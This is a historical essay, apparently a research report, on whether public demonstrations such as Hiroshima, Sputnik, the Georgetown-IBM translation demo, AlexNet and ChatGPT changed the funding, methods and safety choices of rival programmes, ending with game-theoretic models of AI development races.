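- Geologists would search for uranium at home, and the state would exploit deposits in countries such as Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia.
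- Beria would direct all foreign intelligence work on atomic bombs.

Holloway (2004), in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, describes this as the point when Stalin turned a research project into a high-priority industrial effort. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the programme. Most were miners, prospectors and construction workers, but about 100,000 were at the weapons laboratory and the plants that made bomb material.

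A rough comparison with the earlier trend suggests how unusual this growth was. Adding 400 people to a project of 1,000 is growth of 40 per cent. At that rate every year, the project would have employed about 7,500 people by 1951. It actually employed 13 times as many, even without counting the miners and builders. The comparison is crude, because a successful laboratory would eventually have needed factories, but steadily continuing the old plans would not have brought the project close to its actual size.

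Hiroshima was not the only reason the Soviet atomic project grew after 1945. The end of the war freed workers and materials, and the Soviet Union also began to invest heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines. Stalin expected another great war in twenty or thirty years and wanted to be ready for it. The atomic project would therefore probably have grown without Hiroshima. But it is much less likely that Stalin would have made it the top priority of a state that had just lost some 26 million people if nobody had shown that the bomb worked.

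In August 1945 the Soviet Union could give its bomb project priority, but it did not know where it would find enough uranium. Khariton helped find about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany, which by Kurchatov's estimate saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Later, faults shut down the first plutonium production reactor for a year. Kurchatov had originally aimed for a bomb in 1947, but the first test came in August 1949.

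To save time, Kurchatov and Khariton copied the American plutonium bomb, which the spy Klaus Fuchs had described. The test in New Mexico and the bombing of Nagasaki had proved that this design worked. The American demonstrations therefore influenced the Soviet choice of design as well as the budget, though only because spies had supplied the details.

The bomb also created an opportunity for international control, but governments did not agree on any. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews studies of this period, when officials seriously considered giving an international body control of nuclear materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The United States proposed a version of this, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in 1946. According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Holloway adds that the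 two governments had no substantive talks about the bomb between Hiroshima and the opening of the UN negotiations in June 1946.

### Truman's hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet Union tried to hide its atomic test of August 1949, but the United States detected it and Truman announced it on 23 September. The Soviet news agency blamed the blast on construction work, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*. The news came as a shock because the American air force had predicted a Soviet bomb by 1952, while the army had guessed 1960 and the navy 1965. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which reports these forecasts, puts the American stockpile at 56 bombs in January 1949.

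Some officials wanted to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb. An ordinary atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses such an explosion to fuse light atoms, which can release far more energy.

American physicists had been working on the hydrogen bomb for years. Hans Bethe led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory. His *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (1982) recounts that Edward Teller suggested the weapon in 1942 and that theoretical work on the main design continued after the war. The laboratory planned a full set of calculations in September 1948 and had almost finished the mathematical preparation by December 1949, but it still lacked a computer that could run the calculations. In summer 1948 it also scheduled a test of a "boosted" bomb, an ordinary atomic bomb that uses a little fusion fuel to improve its efficiency.

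After the Soviet test, the United States had to decide whether to make the hydrogen bomb a priority. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers opposed an all-out effort. Lewis Strauss, a commissioner, wrote to Truman that the country should not give up a weapon that an enemy could be expected to have (Atomic Archive, *Letter to President Harry S Truman*).

Truman sided with Strauss on 31 January 1950, but he directed the commission only to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible and to settle the scale and pace of development with the Defense Department, according to NonPro Archive's *Page 4 from Truman* (2023). In public he said only that the commission would continue its work, but newspapers reported an order to build the bomb. In early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

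The laboratory then found that the design it was pursuing did not work. Stanislaw Ulam and a colleague checked Teller's 1946 calculations by hand and showed they were wrong. The bomb would have needed an extraordinary amount of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. Further calculations in the summer of 1950 were even less promising. A workable design emerged only between January and May 1951, and Ulam found his part of it while studying ordinary atomic bombs. Bethe concludes that the project had not been ready for a crash programme in 1949.

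Truman's decision still mattered. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Teller and Ulam's design came out of active work on the problem. The crash programme kept people doing that work, and once they had a solution, the country was ready to build it. The first full test, code-named Mike, took place in November 1952 and released energy equal to about 10 million tons of TNT.

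#### York's counterfactual

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons, asked what would have happened if Truman had followed his advisers. His scenario changed only Truman's decision, so other American weapons research continued. He assumed that the Soviet Union would still have tested a large, partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, and that the United States would then have started its own crash programme.

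The real programme took about 33 months from Truman's announcement to the Mike test. A programme of the same length starting in August 1953 would have led to a test in spring 1956. York thought it could have gone several months faster, because computers had improved by then and boosted-bomb tests would have supplied useful data.

He was less sure about the Soviet side. In his most probable scenario, Soviet scientists took longer without Mike as evidence that a much better design existed. In his worst plausible scenario, they were just as quick as in reality.

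| First multi-megaton test | What happened | Most probable scenario | Worst plausible scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | November 1952 | 1955 or 1956 | 1955 or 1956 |
| Soviet Union | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

By York's dates, Truman's decision brought the American hydrogen bomb forward by about three years and may have brought the Soviet one forward by two or three. Without that decision, even in the worst case, the two countries would have reached the weapon at about the same time, and the United States would have kept a huge lead in ordinary atomic bombs. By Wellerstein's figures, the United States had 3,057 nuclear weapons in 1955 and the Soviet Union had 200.

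The estimate of the Soviet delay is the weakest part of the argument, because historians still dispute when and how Soviet scientists found their design. York suggested that they might have learned something from Mike's fallout, but the Soviet scientists later claimed to have bungled the analysis. If just knowing that a better design was possible sped them up, keeping Mike's design secret could not have prevented that effect.

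### Was the United States already on its way to space?

The Soviet Union put Sputnik, a 184-pound metal sphere with a radio transmitter, into orbit on 4 October 1957. Both superpowers had promised satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a period of scientific cooperation from July 1957 to December 1958. The White House had announced the American plan in July 1955, and the Navy expected its Vanguard project to launch a small satellite in the spring of 1958.

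The United States could have launched a satellite before the Soviet Union did. On 20 September 1956 an Army rocket called Jupiter-C climbed to 682 miles. It needed only a live fourth stage to reach orbit, according to Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space*. Before the flight, a general telephoned the rocket's designer, Wernher von Braun, and ordered him to check in person that this stage was a dummy. *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024) reports that after Sputnik, the deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, told President Eisenhower that the Army could have orbited a satellite a year or more earlier.

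The government had held the Army back partly for legal reasons. It wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from space, but nobody knew whether a satellite could lawfully pass over another country. In 1950 an analyst at the think tank RAND had suggested setting a precedent by flying a harmless scientific satellite first. Vanguard used rockets from scientific research, so it suited this purpose better than an Army missile from the designer of Germany's V-2.

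Sputnik set the precedent instead, because no government protested when it passed overhead. According to a NASA history, Quarles told Eisenhower four days after the launch that the Russians had unintentionally done the United States a good turn.

Judged by when the runner-up launched, Sputnik was only a few months early. On 8 November 1957, after a second and much heavier Soviet satellite had carried a dog into orbit, the Army received public permission to launch. Von Braun's team launched Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958, 119 days after Sputnik. A Vanguard rocket exploded on its launch pad in December, but another put a satellite into orbit on 17 March. If Vanguard would have launched on that date anyway, using the Army's rocket brought the first American satellite forward by about six weeks.

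American missile programmes were further along still. Annual spending on missiles had risen from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957, and the air force and army between them had four ballistic missiles in development. Critics took Sputnik as proof of a "missile gap". The government's Gaither Committee, which had begun work in April 1957, called for an extra $3 billion to $5 billion a year for defence. Eisenhower knew from secret U-2 spy flights that Soviet missiles were less advanced than they seemed, but he couldn't say so publicly.

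Eisenhower accepted an increase of about $2 billion, which *Eisenhower for Our Time* attributes to Sputnik, the report and the claims of a missile gap together. In December 1957 his science adviser, James Killian, judged American missile progress impressive. Wilkinson writes in *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space* that the feared gap never opened.

The public was also calmer than the phrase "Sputnik crisis" implies. In one survey, 95 per cent of Americans had heard of the satellite, but 40 per cent had dismissed it without serious thought. Eisenhower's approval rating fell from 79 per cent in January 1957 to 57 per cent in November, but the economy was struggling and he had sent troops to Little Rock to enforce school integration. The survey's pollster concluded that Sputnik had not lowered the president's popularity any further. Most of the pressure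 on him came from politicians, journalists, scientists and defence companies, many of whom stood to gain from a larger response.

#### Continuity or a larger state?

Shanahan (2014), in *Eisenhower's Parallel Track*, argues that Sputnik had no impact on the policies already in place. Eisenhower had been developing missiles and reconnaissance since his first years in office, and had kept the scientific satellite separate from both. In Shanahan's view, the 1958 law that created NASA, the civilian space agency, was the next step in the same strategy. He was disputing a long tradition of historians who saw Eisenhower as a passive president reacting to a Soviet triumph.

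In his history of the space age, *...the Heavens and the Earth* (1985), Walter McDougall argued that Sputnik led the United States to accept a permanent role for the state in organising and paying for technological change, even in peacetime. The main evidence is the new institutions of 1958, and some of them had much older roots than others.

NASA took much of its organisation from an aeronautics committee founded in 1915, but the decision to have a civilian space agency was newer. On 4 February 1958 Eisenhower told Republican leaders that he would rather leave all space work in the Defense Department. "I don't think we have an enemy on the moon!" he said. Killian and other science advisers persuaded him within weeks, while senators promoted rival plans. Eisenhower may have exaggerated for effect, but his resistance is hard to reconcile with the claim that NASA simply continued his policy.

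The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) had less precedent. In early 1958, the defence secretary put military space projects under this new agency to stop the army, navy and air force from competing over them. ARPA continued to fund military research long after the emergency ended.

The National Defense Education Act paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and better teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Marion Folsom, the secretary responsible for education, recalled that he and Eisenhower had decided before Sputnik to shift their education plans towards mathematics and science. Their earlier bills to build classrooms had run into disputes over racial segregation. After Sputnik, members of Congress were eager to be seen helping the country catch up. They replaced the proposed scholarships with loans, and Eisenhower signed the act on 2 September 1958. Without Sputnik,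 the plan might well have stalled, as the classroom bills had.

Shanahan and McDougall are partly answering different questions. Shanahan is convincing about satellites, missiles and reconnaissance, where the main programmes began before October 1957. McDougall's argument fits the new institutions better, since they outlasted the panic and gave the government a larger civilian role. But the growth in missile spending shows that the government was already paying for technology on a large scale before Sputnik. Sputnik widened that role into education and civilian space, and made it easier to defend in public.

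### Which decisions moved

Leaders moved fastest when they could act by decree. Laws took longer, even with Sputnik in the headlines.

| Decision | What existed beforehand | What was new | Time from the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic programme, 1945 | A research project of about 1,000 people | Top priority, an industrial organisation, its own budget | 14 days |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Eight years of theory | Presidential backing, then an all-out effort | 130 days |
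| Army satellite, 1957 | A tested rocket | Permission to launch | 35 days |
| NASA, 1958 | An aeronautics committee | A civilian space agency | 298 days |
| National Defense Education Act, 1958 | A plan for science and mathematics teaching | Votes in Congress | 333 days |

The three events changed priorities, budgets and organisations. They had much less effect on scientific discoveries and supplies of scarce materials. Despite Stalin's decree, his geologists did not find uranium where they first looked, and Teller's calculations were still wrong after Truman's order. International agreements hardly changed, except that governments accepted the right to send satellites over other countries by not objecting.

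Programmes also changed less when their governments were already pushing them hard. The Soviet atomic project was small in 1945, so it could grow a hundredfold. American missiles already had top priority in 1957, so even a national scare could add comparatively little. If AI development works the same way, a demonstration should most affect organisations that understand the technology but have not yet committed much money to it.

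## Did AI's early demonstrations change its methods or only its funding?

At the start of 1954, American agencies understood that a computer might translate Russian, but they had committed very little money to the idea. On 7 January, a demonstration at IBM's headquarters in New York made machine translation front-page news. An operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, judges that machine translation has probably never had more influential publicity.

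### Georgetown and IBM, 1954

The idea of machine translation was by then about seven years old. Andrew Booth and Richard Richens had simulated word-for-word translation with punched cards in 1948, and a 1949 memorandum by the mathematician Warren Weaver had led several American universities to take up the subject. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) appointed a researcher, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in 1951 and held the field's first conference in June 1952.

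Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute, went to that conference as a sceptic and left convinced that the field needed a working experiment more than further theory. He knew IBM's head, Thomas Watson, who agreed to help. Georgetown's linguist Paul Garvin wrote the rules and IBM's Peter Sheridan programmed them. The system had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately. The team chose more than sixty sentences for it, mostly about organic chemistry.

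Each dictionary entry held one or two English equivalents and up to three code numbers. The stem *ugl-* could mean "coal" or "angle". Its first code, 121, made the machine check the next entry for a 221 or a 222. The ending *-a* had the code 222, so the machine chose the second meaning, "angle". Other codes made it swap two words or leave one out. The program never identified nouns, verbs or sentence structure.

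Some of the codes made sense only for the chosen sentences. The program had to translate one Russian verb as "appears" in "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning" but as "constitutes" in "International understanding constitutes an important factor". It chose between them using a code on the preceding noun, and Garvin had given "Vladimir" the code for "appears" and "understanding" the code for "constitutes". The sentences also contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses.

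Hutchins doesn't regard this as fraud. The program ran, and with more vocabulary it could have translated other chemistry sentences built on the same patterns. But he finds that the team wrote the entries for the general sentences specially for the demonstration, and journalists preferred to quote those sentences. Dostert called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk", after the Wright brothers' first flight. He also predicted that machines might translate texts on important subjects in several languages within five years, perhaps three.

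#### Who paid, and when

Dostert wanted the 1954 Georgetown-IBM demonstration to attract research money. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, calls the system a "showcase" rather than a prototype. His two accounts differ on how soon Georgetown received funding. In one, he describes money from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) as the immediate result, but in the other he finds no official support until June 1956.

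The grant dates suggest that large-scale funding for machine translation came well after the Georgetown demonstration of January 1954. They appear in the 1966 report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reviewed the field for its American sponsors. The Navy began supporting machine translation in 1953, before the demonstration, and MIT received $18,700 in October 1954. Georgetown received its first $100,000 on 29 June 1956, almost thirty months after the demonstration, and $65,000 of that came from the CIA. The largest sums came later still, from the Air Force, whose spending rose from $400,000 in fiscal year 1956 to $1.5 million in 1959.

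Part of the demonstration's effect seems to have come through the Soviet response. Dmitrij Panov, director of the Soviet Institute of Scientific Information, visited IBM in early 1954 and apparently saw the system. His survey of the prospects for computing that October prompted the KGB to support translation research at a computer institute. The institute ran its first trials in late 1955 and had a prototype with 952 English words by 1956. According to Hutchins, it seemed at the time that Soviet interest had finally released the money for Georgetown. *The Forgetting and Rediscovery of Soviet Machine Translation* (2020) describes a boom in Soviet machine translation from about 1955 to 1965, in explicit competition with the United States.

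The Soviet Union had other reasons to start translation research then. After Stalin's death in 1953, the authorities lifted earlier restrictions on this kind of computing, and a large new computer was under construction. The demonstration probably brought the research forward, but it does not account for the whole programme.

The 1954 demonstration had even less influence on technique. Once Georgetown had its grant, the new team examined the demonstration's coding for a few months and abandoned it. By January 1957, four groups at Georgetown were testing four different approaches against each other. The Soviet system did copy the demonstration's method of choosing between translations with a series of yes-or-no questions about neighbouring words. But it also recorded whether each word was a noun, verb or adjective, and kept the analysis of English separate from the production of Russian, so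 its designers could extend it to new subjects.

Other American researchers disliked the publicity, and they had little to copy. As late as 1956, one of Booth's colleagues in London complained that people had published very little about how the system worked. One useful result of the publicity was the journal *Mechanical Translation*, which two MIT researchers founded in 1954. Many in the field had learned of the Georgetown project from the newspapers and saw that they could no longer rely on personal contacts to keep up with each other's work.

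#### ALPAC and the end of the money

The agencies set up ALPAC in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its members first asked whether the government needed machine translation, and found that it did not. One federal translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The committee estimated that about $20 million had been spent on machine translation and related subjects over ten years. Its chapter *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics* points out that this was more than the government spent on translation in a year.

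The machines' output was also poor. The committee printed samples from four recent systems, including one in which a descendant of Georgetown's program had translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets". In one test, people who read raw machine translations of physics papers worked 21 per cent more slowly than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. When Georgetown tried to produce usable text in 1962, people had to correct the output, and the whole process took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

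ALPAC concluded that there was no immediate prospect of useful machine translation. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, says the committee's report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, and Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had projects. Part of the decline came before the report. Projects at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan ended in 1962, Georgetown received no money after 1963, and Harvard's project stopped in 1964. Two others, at Wayne State and the University of Texas, continued into the 1970s. Hutchins also thinks American spending on the research was nearer $12 million or $13 million, less than the committee's total, which included computer equipment and work in neighbouring fields.

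#### Did the demonstration make the collapse worse?

The best evidence that it did is in the report. The committee printed eleven sentences that it attributed to the 1954 experiment, such as "TNT is produced from coal", next to the samples from 1964, and observed that the older ones were more readable. It called such early results "deceptively encouraging". A reader could easily conclude that the machines had become worse after ten years and millions of dollars of spending.

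Hutchins considers the comparison invalid because the 1954 system could handle only a small range of sentences, while the later ones had to translate a real article on space biology. That is a fair objection to how the committee presented the comparison. But the committee did describe the 1954 sentences as "simple, or selected" text and noted elsewhere that good results on such text were of no practical use, so it had not mistaken the demonstration for a working translation system. It based its decision mainly on costs, reading tests and the supply of human translators, and would probably have decided much the same without the 1954 demonstration.

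The demonstration did more damage by raising expectations. Hutchins argues that sponsors accepted optimistic forecasts too readily and funded projects too freely, which left more funding to cut when the results disappointed. He also blames the demonstration for many researchers' unstated assumption that they should aim for high-quality translation without human help. They neglected tools for human translators, which ALPAC found most promising. Researchers dropped the techniques used in 1954, but they may have kept the demonstration's goal for a decade.

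### Japan's Fifth Generation

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign researchers to a conference in Tokyo and described a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. These machines would run many processors in parallel and draw logical conclusions from stored facts, and people could talk to them in ordinary language. The project began in April 1982 at a new institute under Kazuhiro Fuchi.

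Unlike Dostert, who had a program to run, the Japanese had only a plan. Foreigners took it seriously mainly because an earlier project under the same ministry had helped Japanese companies catch up with American makers of memory chips. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck made the threat famous and urged the United States to respond with its own national effort.

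The American response came from DARPA, the defence research agency founded as ARPA after Sputnik. In October 1983 it published a plan for a Strategic Computing programme that would cost about $600 million over the first five years. The agency promised the army a self-driving vehicle, the air force a computerised assistant for pilots and the navy a system for managing battles.

*Strategic Computing* (2002), by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, traces the programme's vision to Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. Kahn had long believed that AI researchers needed much better machines, and that chips, computer designs and AI software should advance together. DARPA was already paying universities to design advanced chips in the late 1970s, before the Tokyo conference. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, promoted the programme to Congress. He insisted on the military applications because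 Congress could understand them more easily than a general improvement in computing, and he could point to the Japanese project as a rival.

Japan's announcement helped create a political opportunity to fund DARPA's ideas, but by the prior-plans test it was not their source. Kahn had a research agenda but no approved budget, and such agendas often stay unfunded. Without the Japanese project, DARPA would probably still have expanded its computing research, but perhaps more slowly and with less emphasis on machine intelligence. A group of American firms also reacted by forming a joint research company, MCC, in 1982, although its founders were worried about Japanese chips as well.

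Britain sent a delegation to Tokyo, and in 1982 the government asked a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom to propose a response. The Alvey Programme began in 1983 with £350 million over five years, £200 million from the government and the rest from industry. It covered chips, software engineering, the design of systems for human users, and AI under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems". This was a reversal for British AI, which had been short of money since 1973, when the research council cut support in response to a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill.

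Europe's ESPRIT programme was less clearly a response to Japan's plan. Wayne Sandholtz shows in *High-Tech Europe* (1992) that Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, had already begun talks with the heads of twelve large electronics companies. The companies were losing ground to American and Japanese firms and wanted to share the cost of research. ESPRIT started with a pilot phase in 1983, and governments approved the main programme in February 1984, at 1.5 billion European currency units over five years. The Japanese plan made the programme seem more urgent, but the companies would have had the same problem without it.

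The Alvey programme ended after its first term, while ESPRIT went through several more phases until the late 1990s. DARPA spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing in the decade to 1993, but it cut the AI work sharply in the late 1980s under a new office head, Jacob Schwartz, and moved towards high-performance computing in general. The Japanese institute built parallel machines that ran logic programs quickly, but by then ordinary computers had improved so much that few customers wanted specialised ones.

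None of this changed the main methods of AI. In the early 1980s the leading approach was the expert system, a program that applies hundreds or thousands of rules collected from human specialists. American companies were using such programs before 1981. The new money paid for more of them and for faster machines to run them, and interest fell when the programs proved expensive to maintain. Logic programming, which Japan chose, attracted followers in Europe but never became the standard way to build AI.

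### AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began to publish in 2009. From 2010 they ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per picture, and it made an error if all five were wrong. The teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million pictures, and the organisers tested them on different ones.

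Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 contest with an error rate of 15.3 per cent. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The Toronto team used extra training pictures to reach 15.3 per cent, so the table instead shows its result using only the contest's own data.

| Year | Entry | Method | Error |
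|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Winner | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Winner | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Runner-up | Hand-designed features | 26.2% |
| 2012 | Winner (AlexNet) | Deep neural network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Winner | Deep neural network | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Winner | Deep neural network | 6.7% |

Most of the losing teams used two stages. A hand-designed program measured edges, textures and colours in each picture, and a second program learned which combinations of measurements went with which category. AlexNet, as the Toronto program became known, learned both stages together. It was a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters across a picture, feeds the results to another layer of filters, and so on. Training adjusted its 60 million parameters to make the last layer give the right category. This took five or six days on two graphics processors,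 which are chips made for video games and can do many simple calculations at once.

With the old methods, the winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011. At that pace, they would have needed about four more years after 2011 to reach 16.4 per cent, or about five if errors had kept falling by the same proportion each year. These estimates rest on only two years of results, and the organisers changed some of the categories in 2012. But neither problem can explain the gap between AlexNet and the runner-up, because both were tested on the same pictures in the same year.

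#### The change already under way

Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories had already trained convolutional networks to read handwritten postcodes in 1989, and banks later used them to read cheques. The networks had trouble with larger pictures because there was too little labelled data and computers were too slow. ImageNet and graphics processors removed those obstacles for everyone at about the same time, and simultaneous discoveries usually happen under such conditions.

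Other groups were winning contests with neural networks before October 2012. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss institute, used convolutional networks on graphics processors to win a contest to recognise German traffic signs. They classified 99.46 per cent of the signs correctly, compared with 98.84 per cent for people. The best rival entry was also a convolutional network, from LeCun's group in New York.

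The change in speech recognition had gone further. In 2011, Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft reported that a deep network had cut the word error rate on recorded telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. Google put a neural speech recogniser into its Android phones in the summer of 2012. By then, researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM had written a joint paper on their results, so four major groups had switched to neural networks for speech recognition before AlexNet's win.

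Google also had a large vision project, a network that Quoc Le and colleagues described in June 2012. They trained it on 16,000 processor cores, using unlabelled pictures that included stills from YouTube videos. It became famous because one of its units responded to cats. On a harder ImageNet test with some 20,000 categories, it classified 15.8 per cent of images correctly, a 70 per cent improvement on the best earlier result.

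#### The next two years

Researchers in computer vision changed course quickly. In their 2015 history of the contest, Olga Russakovsky and colleagues count 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined. The vast majority of that year's entries used deep convolutional networks. Krizhevsky published his code, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could build on it. In late 2013 Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley adapted the Toronto network to find and label several objects in one picture, and raised the best score on a standard test by more than 30 per cent.

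Companies hired the researchers as well as adopting their method. Hinton and his two students formed a company and auctioned it in December 2012. According to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), Google won with a bid of $44 million, against Microsoft, Baidu and the young British firm DeepMind. By mid-2013 Google was using the same kind of network to search users' photographs. Facebook hired LeCun to lead a new AI laboratory in December 2013, and Google bought DeepMind the following month. In 2014 Sutskever and two colleagues at Google applied deep networks to translation, which Dostert had hoped to solve with a hundred rules.

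#### Did AlexNet decide only the date?

The results in speech and traffic signs support the claim that AlexNet determined when vision researchers switched to deep learning, but not whether they would. This is a more modest claim than the one in many accounts, which treat AlexNet as the start of deep learning's success. Several groups had the method, the chips were on sale in shops, and the data were public. The method's advantage was also so large that whoever found it would have had good reason to switch.

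The claim holds only if a runner-up would have reached the same audience, and such a runner-up is harder to name. The Swiss group had beaten people at reading traffic signs more than a year earlier, yet most vision researchers kept their old methods. Traffic signs are flat and standardised, and there are few types, so a sceptic could treat them as a special case. Leading vision groups, by contrast, had been competing on ImageNet for years. Matthew Zeiler, who won in 2013, can't count as an independent runner-up because he had built on AlexNet.

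Still, the contest took place every year, and LeCun's group, the Swiss group and Google all had most of what they needed to enter. One of them would probably have won convincingly within one to three years. On that estimate, AlexNet brought the switch in vision forward by about the same amount of time, and the switch in speech by much less, if at all.

The result may have mattered more for who led the field. If the Swiss group had won in 2013, Google might not have paid so much for three people from Toronto, and other researchers would have received the offers. Sutskever, one of the three, later co-founded OpenAI. These consequences were large for particular people and companies, but it is hard to say whether they changed the technology.

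### Why the methods changed only once

Funding followed all three events, though rarely because of the event alone. It came late after the Georgetown demonstration, and partly in response to a Soviet programme. After the Tokyo conference, it went to research that officials and companies had already begun to organise. Funding came within months of AlexNet, mostly from companies that had already seen neural networks work in speech recognition.

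Only AlexNet was followed by a lasting change in method. Researchers could compare it with their own programs on the same pictures, rerun it and improve it. In 1954 outsiders had no rival system to compare with Georgetown's and no full account of how it worked. In 1981 there was nothing yet to test. Sponsors who couldn't check the method could still act on the promise, or on the fear that a rival country would succeed first.

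AlexNet's method also kept improving after attention had turned elsewhere. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell by more than half between 2012 and 2014, which soon gave people who had switched to the method out of enthusiasm a better reason to stay. Georgetown's translation rules failed as soon as researchers tried to extend them. If a method with that limitation had won a contest spectacularly, it would probably have received funding for a few years and then an unfavourable review.

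## How did GPT-3 and ChatGPT affect rival laboratories?

The researchers AlexNet won over already had the chips and data to copy it, and OpenAI's rivals were later in a similar position. When OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind could afford a model of that size but had not finished one. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several companies had their own chatbots, though few outsiders could use them. GPT-3 and ChatGPT could therefore affect these rivals mainly by changing what they believed about the technology, its customers or each other.

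### Knowing that something can be done

The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1950 that the most important fact anyone could publish about atomic explosives was that they exist. He thought a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it.

The same knowledge changes which projects a company will fund. Suppose a project costs 100 and pays 300 if it works. Directors who give it a 20 per cent chance expect to lose 40 (0.2 × 300 − 100 = −40), so they turn it down. Then a rival shows that it works, and the directors raise their estimate to 90 per cent. They now expect to gain 170 (0.9 × 300 − 100 = +170), although the project costs the same and their engineers have learned nothing about the method.

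Directors would expect to break even if they put the chance of success at one in three. Those who already put it at 40 per cent would have expected a gain of 20 and gone ahead without the demonstration. The demonstration changes the decision only for directors who had thought success too unlikely. Publishing the method lowers the cost instead. If a paper cut the cost to 70, the sceptical directors would still expect to lose 10.

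A demonstration can also discourage rivals. Suppose a project costs 100 and would earn 300 if it succeeded. If the first company takes two thirds of the market, a rival's project would earn only 100, and even a 90 per cent chance of success would leave an expected loss of 10. A company with an existing business to protect may still go ahead if staying out would cost it more, such as 50 in lost customers. Many commentators described Google's position after ChatGPT in roughly this way, because a chatbot that answers questions competes with a search engine.

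### What rivals know about each other

Laboratories that decide to compete must also decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

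A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds it scores 1 − e, where e stands for the enmity between teams. The model assumes that the teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing only its own safety level. Its formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| What teams know about capability | High enmity, capability matters a lot (e = 1, μ = 2) | Lower enmity, capability matters little (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
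|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 0% | 50% |
| Their own only | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In the first column, the danger rises with each extra piece of knowledge. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes just enough risk to keep the runner-up from overtaking. With a lead of 0.3, it cuts its safety level to 0.3, because a runner-up that took no precautions could then only draw level. The chance of disaster is then 70 per cent. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues point out an exception, shown in the second column. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams may be safer knowing everyone's position than knowing only their own.

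*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two effects of revealing capabilities. Rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but may cut corners to win if they learn that they are close. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, calls the second case a race to the bottom. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

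A demonstration could also make developers less careful by convincing them that a large prize is close, even if the real distance has not changed. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers earn a small benefit at each step and one very large prize at the end. A prize of 10,000 is worth 100 per step if 100 steps remain, but only 0.01 per step if a million remain. Near the prize, developers who skip precautions win unless the risk of a setback is high. If skipping them makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, safe behaviour becomes the norm only when that risk exceeds 78 per cent, although everyone would be better off behaving safely at any risk above 33 per cent.

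These models fit a public release only loosely. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team is already in the race, that news does not change anyone's capability, and that the winner takes everything. A release reveals one company's capability but not its rivals'. It may also attract new competitors. In the first column of the table, adding a third team raises the risk with public information from 42 to 53 per cent.

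Rivals can't tell exactly where a company stands from its published test scores. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that nobody can count AI systems the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of what the systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. The theoretical models also contain no measurements of real laboratories. They give reasons to expect an effect on safety, but estimating its size requires evidence of what companies did.

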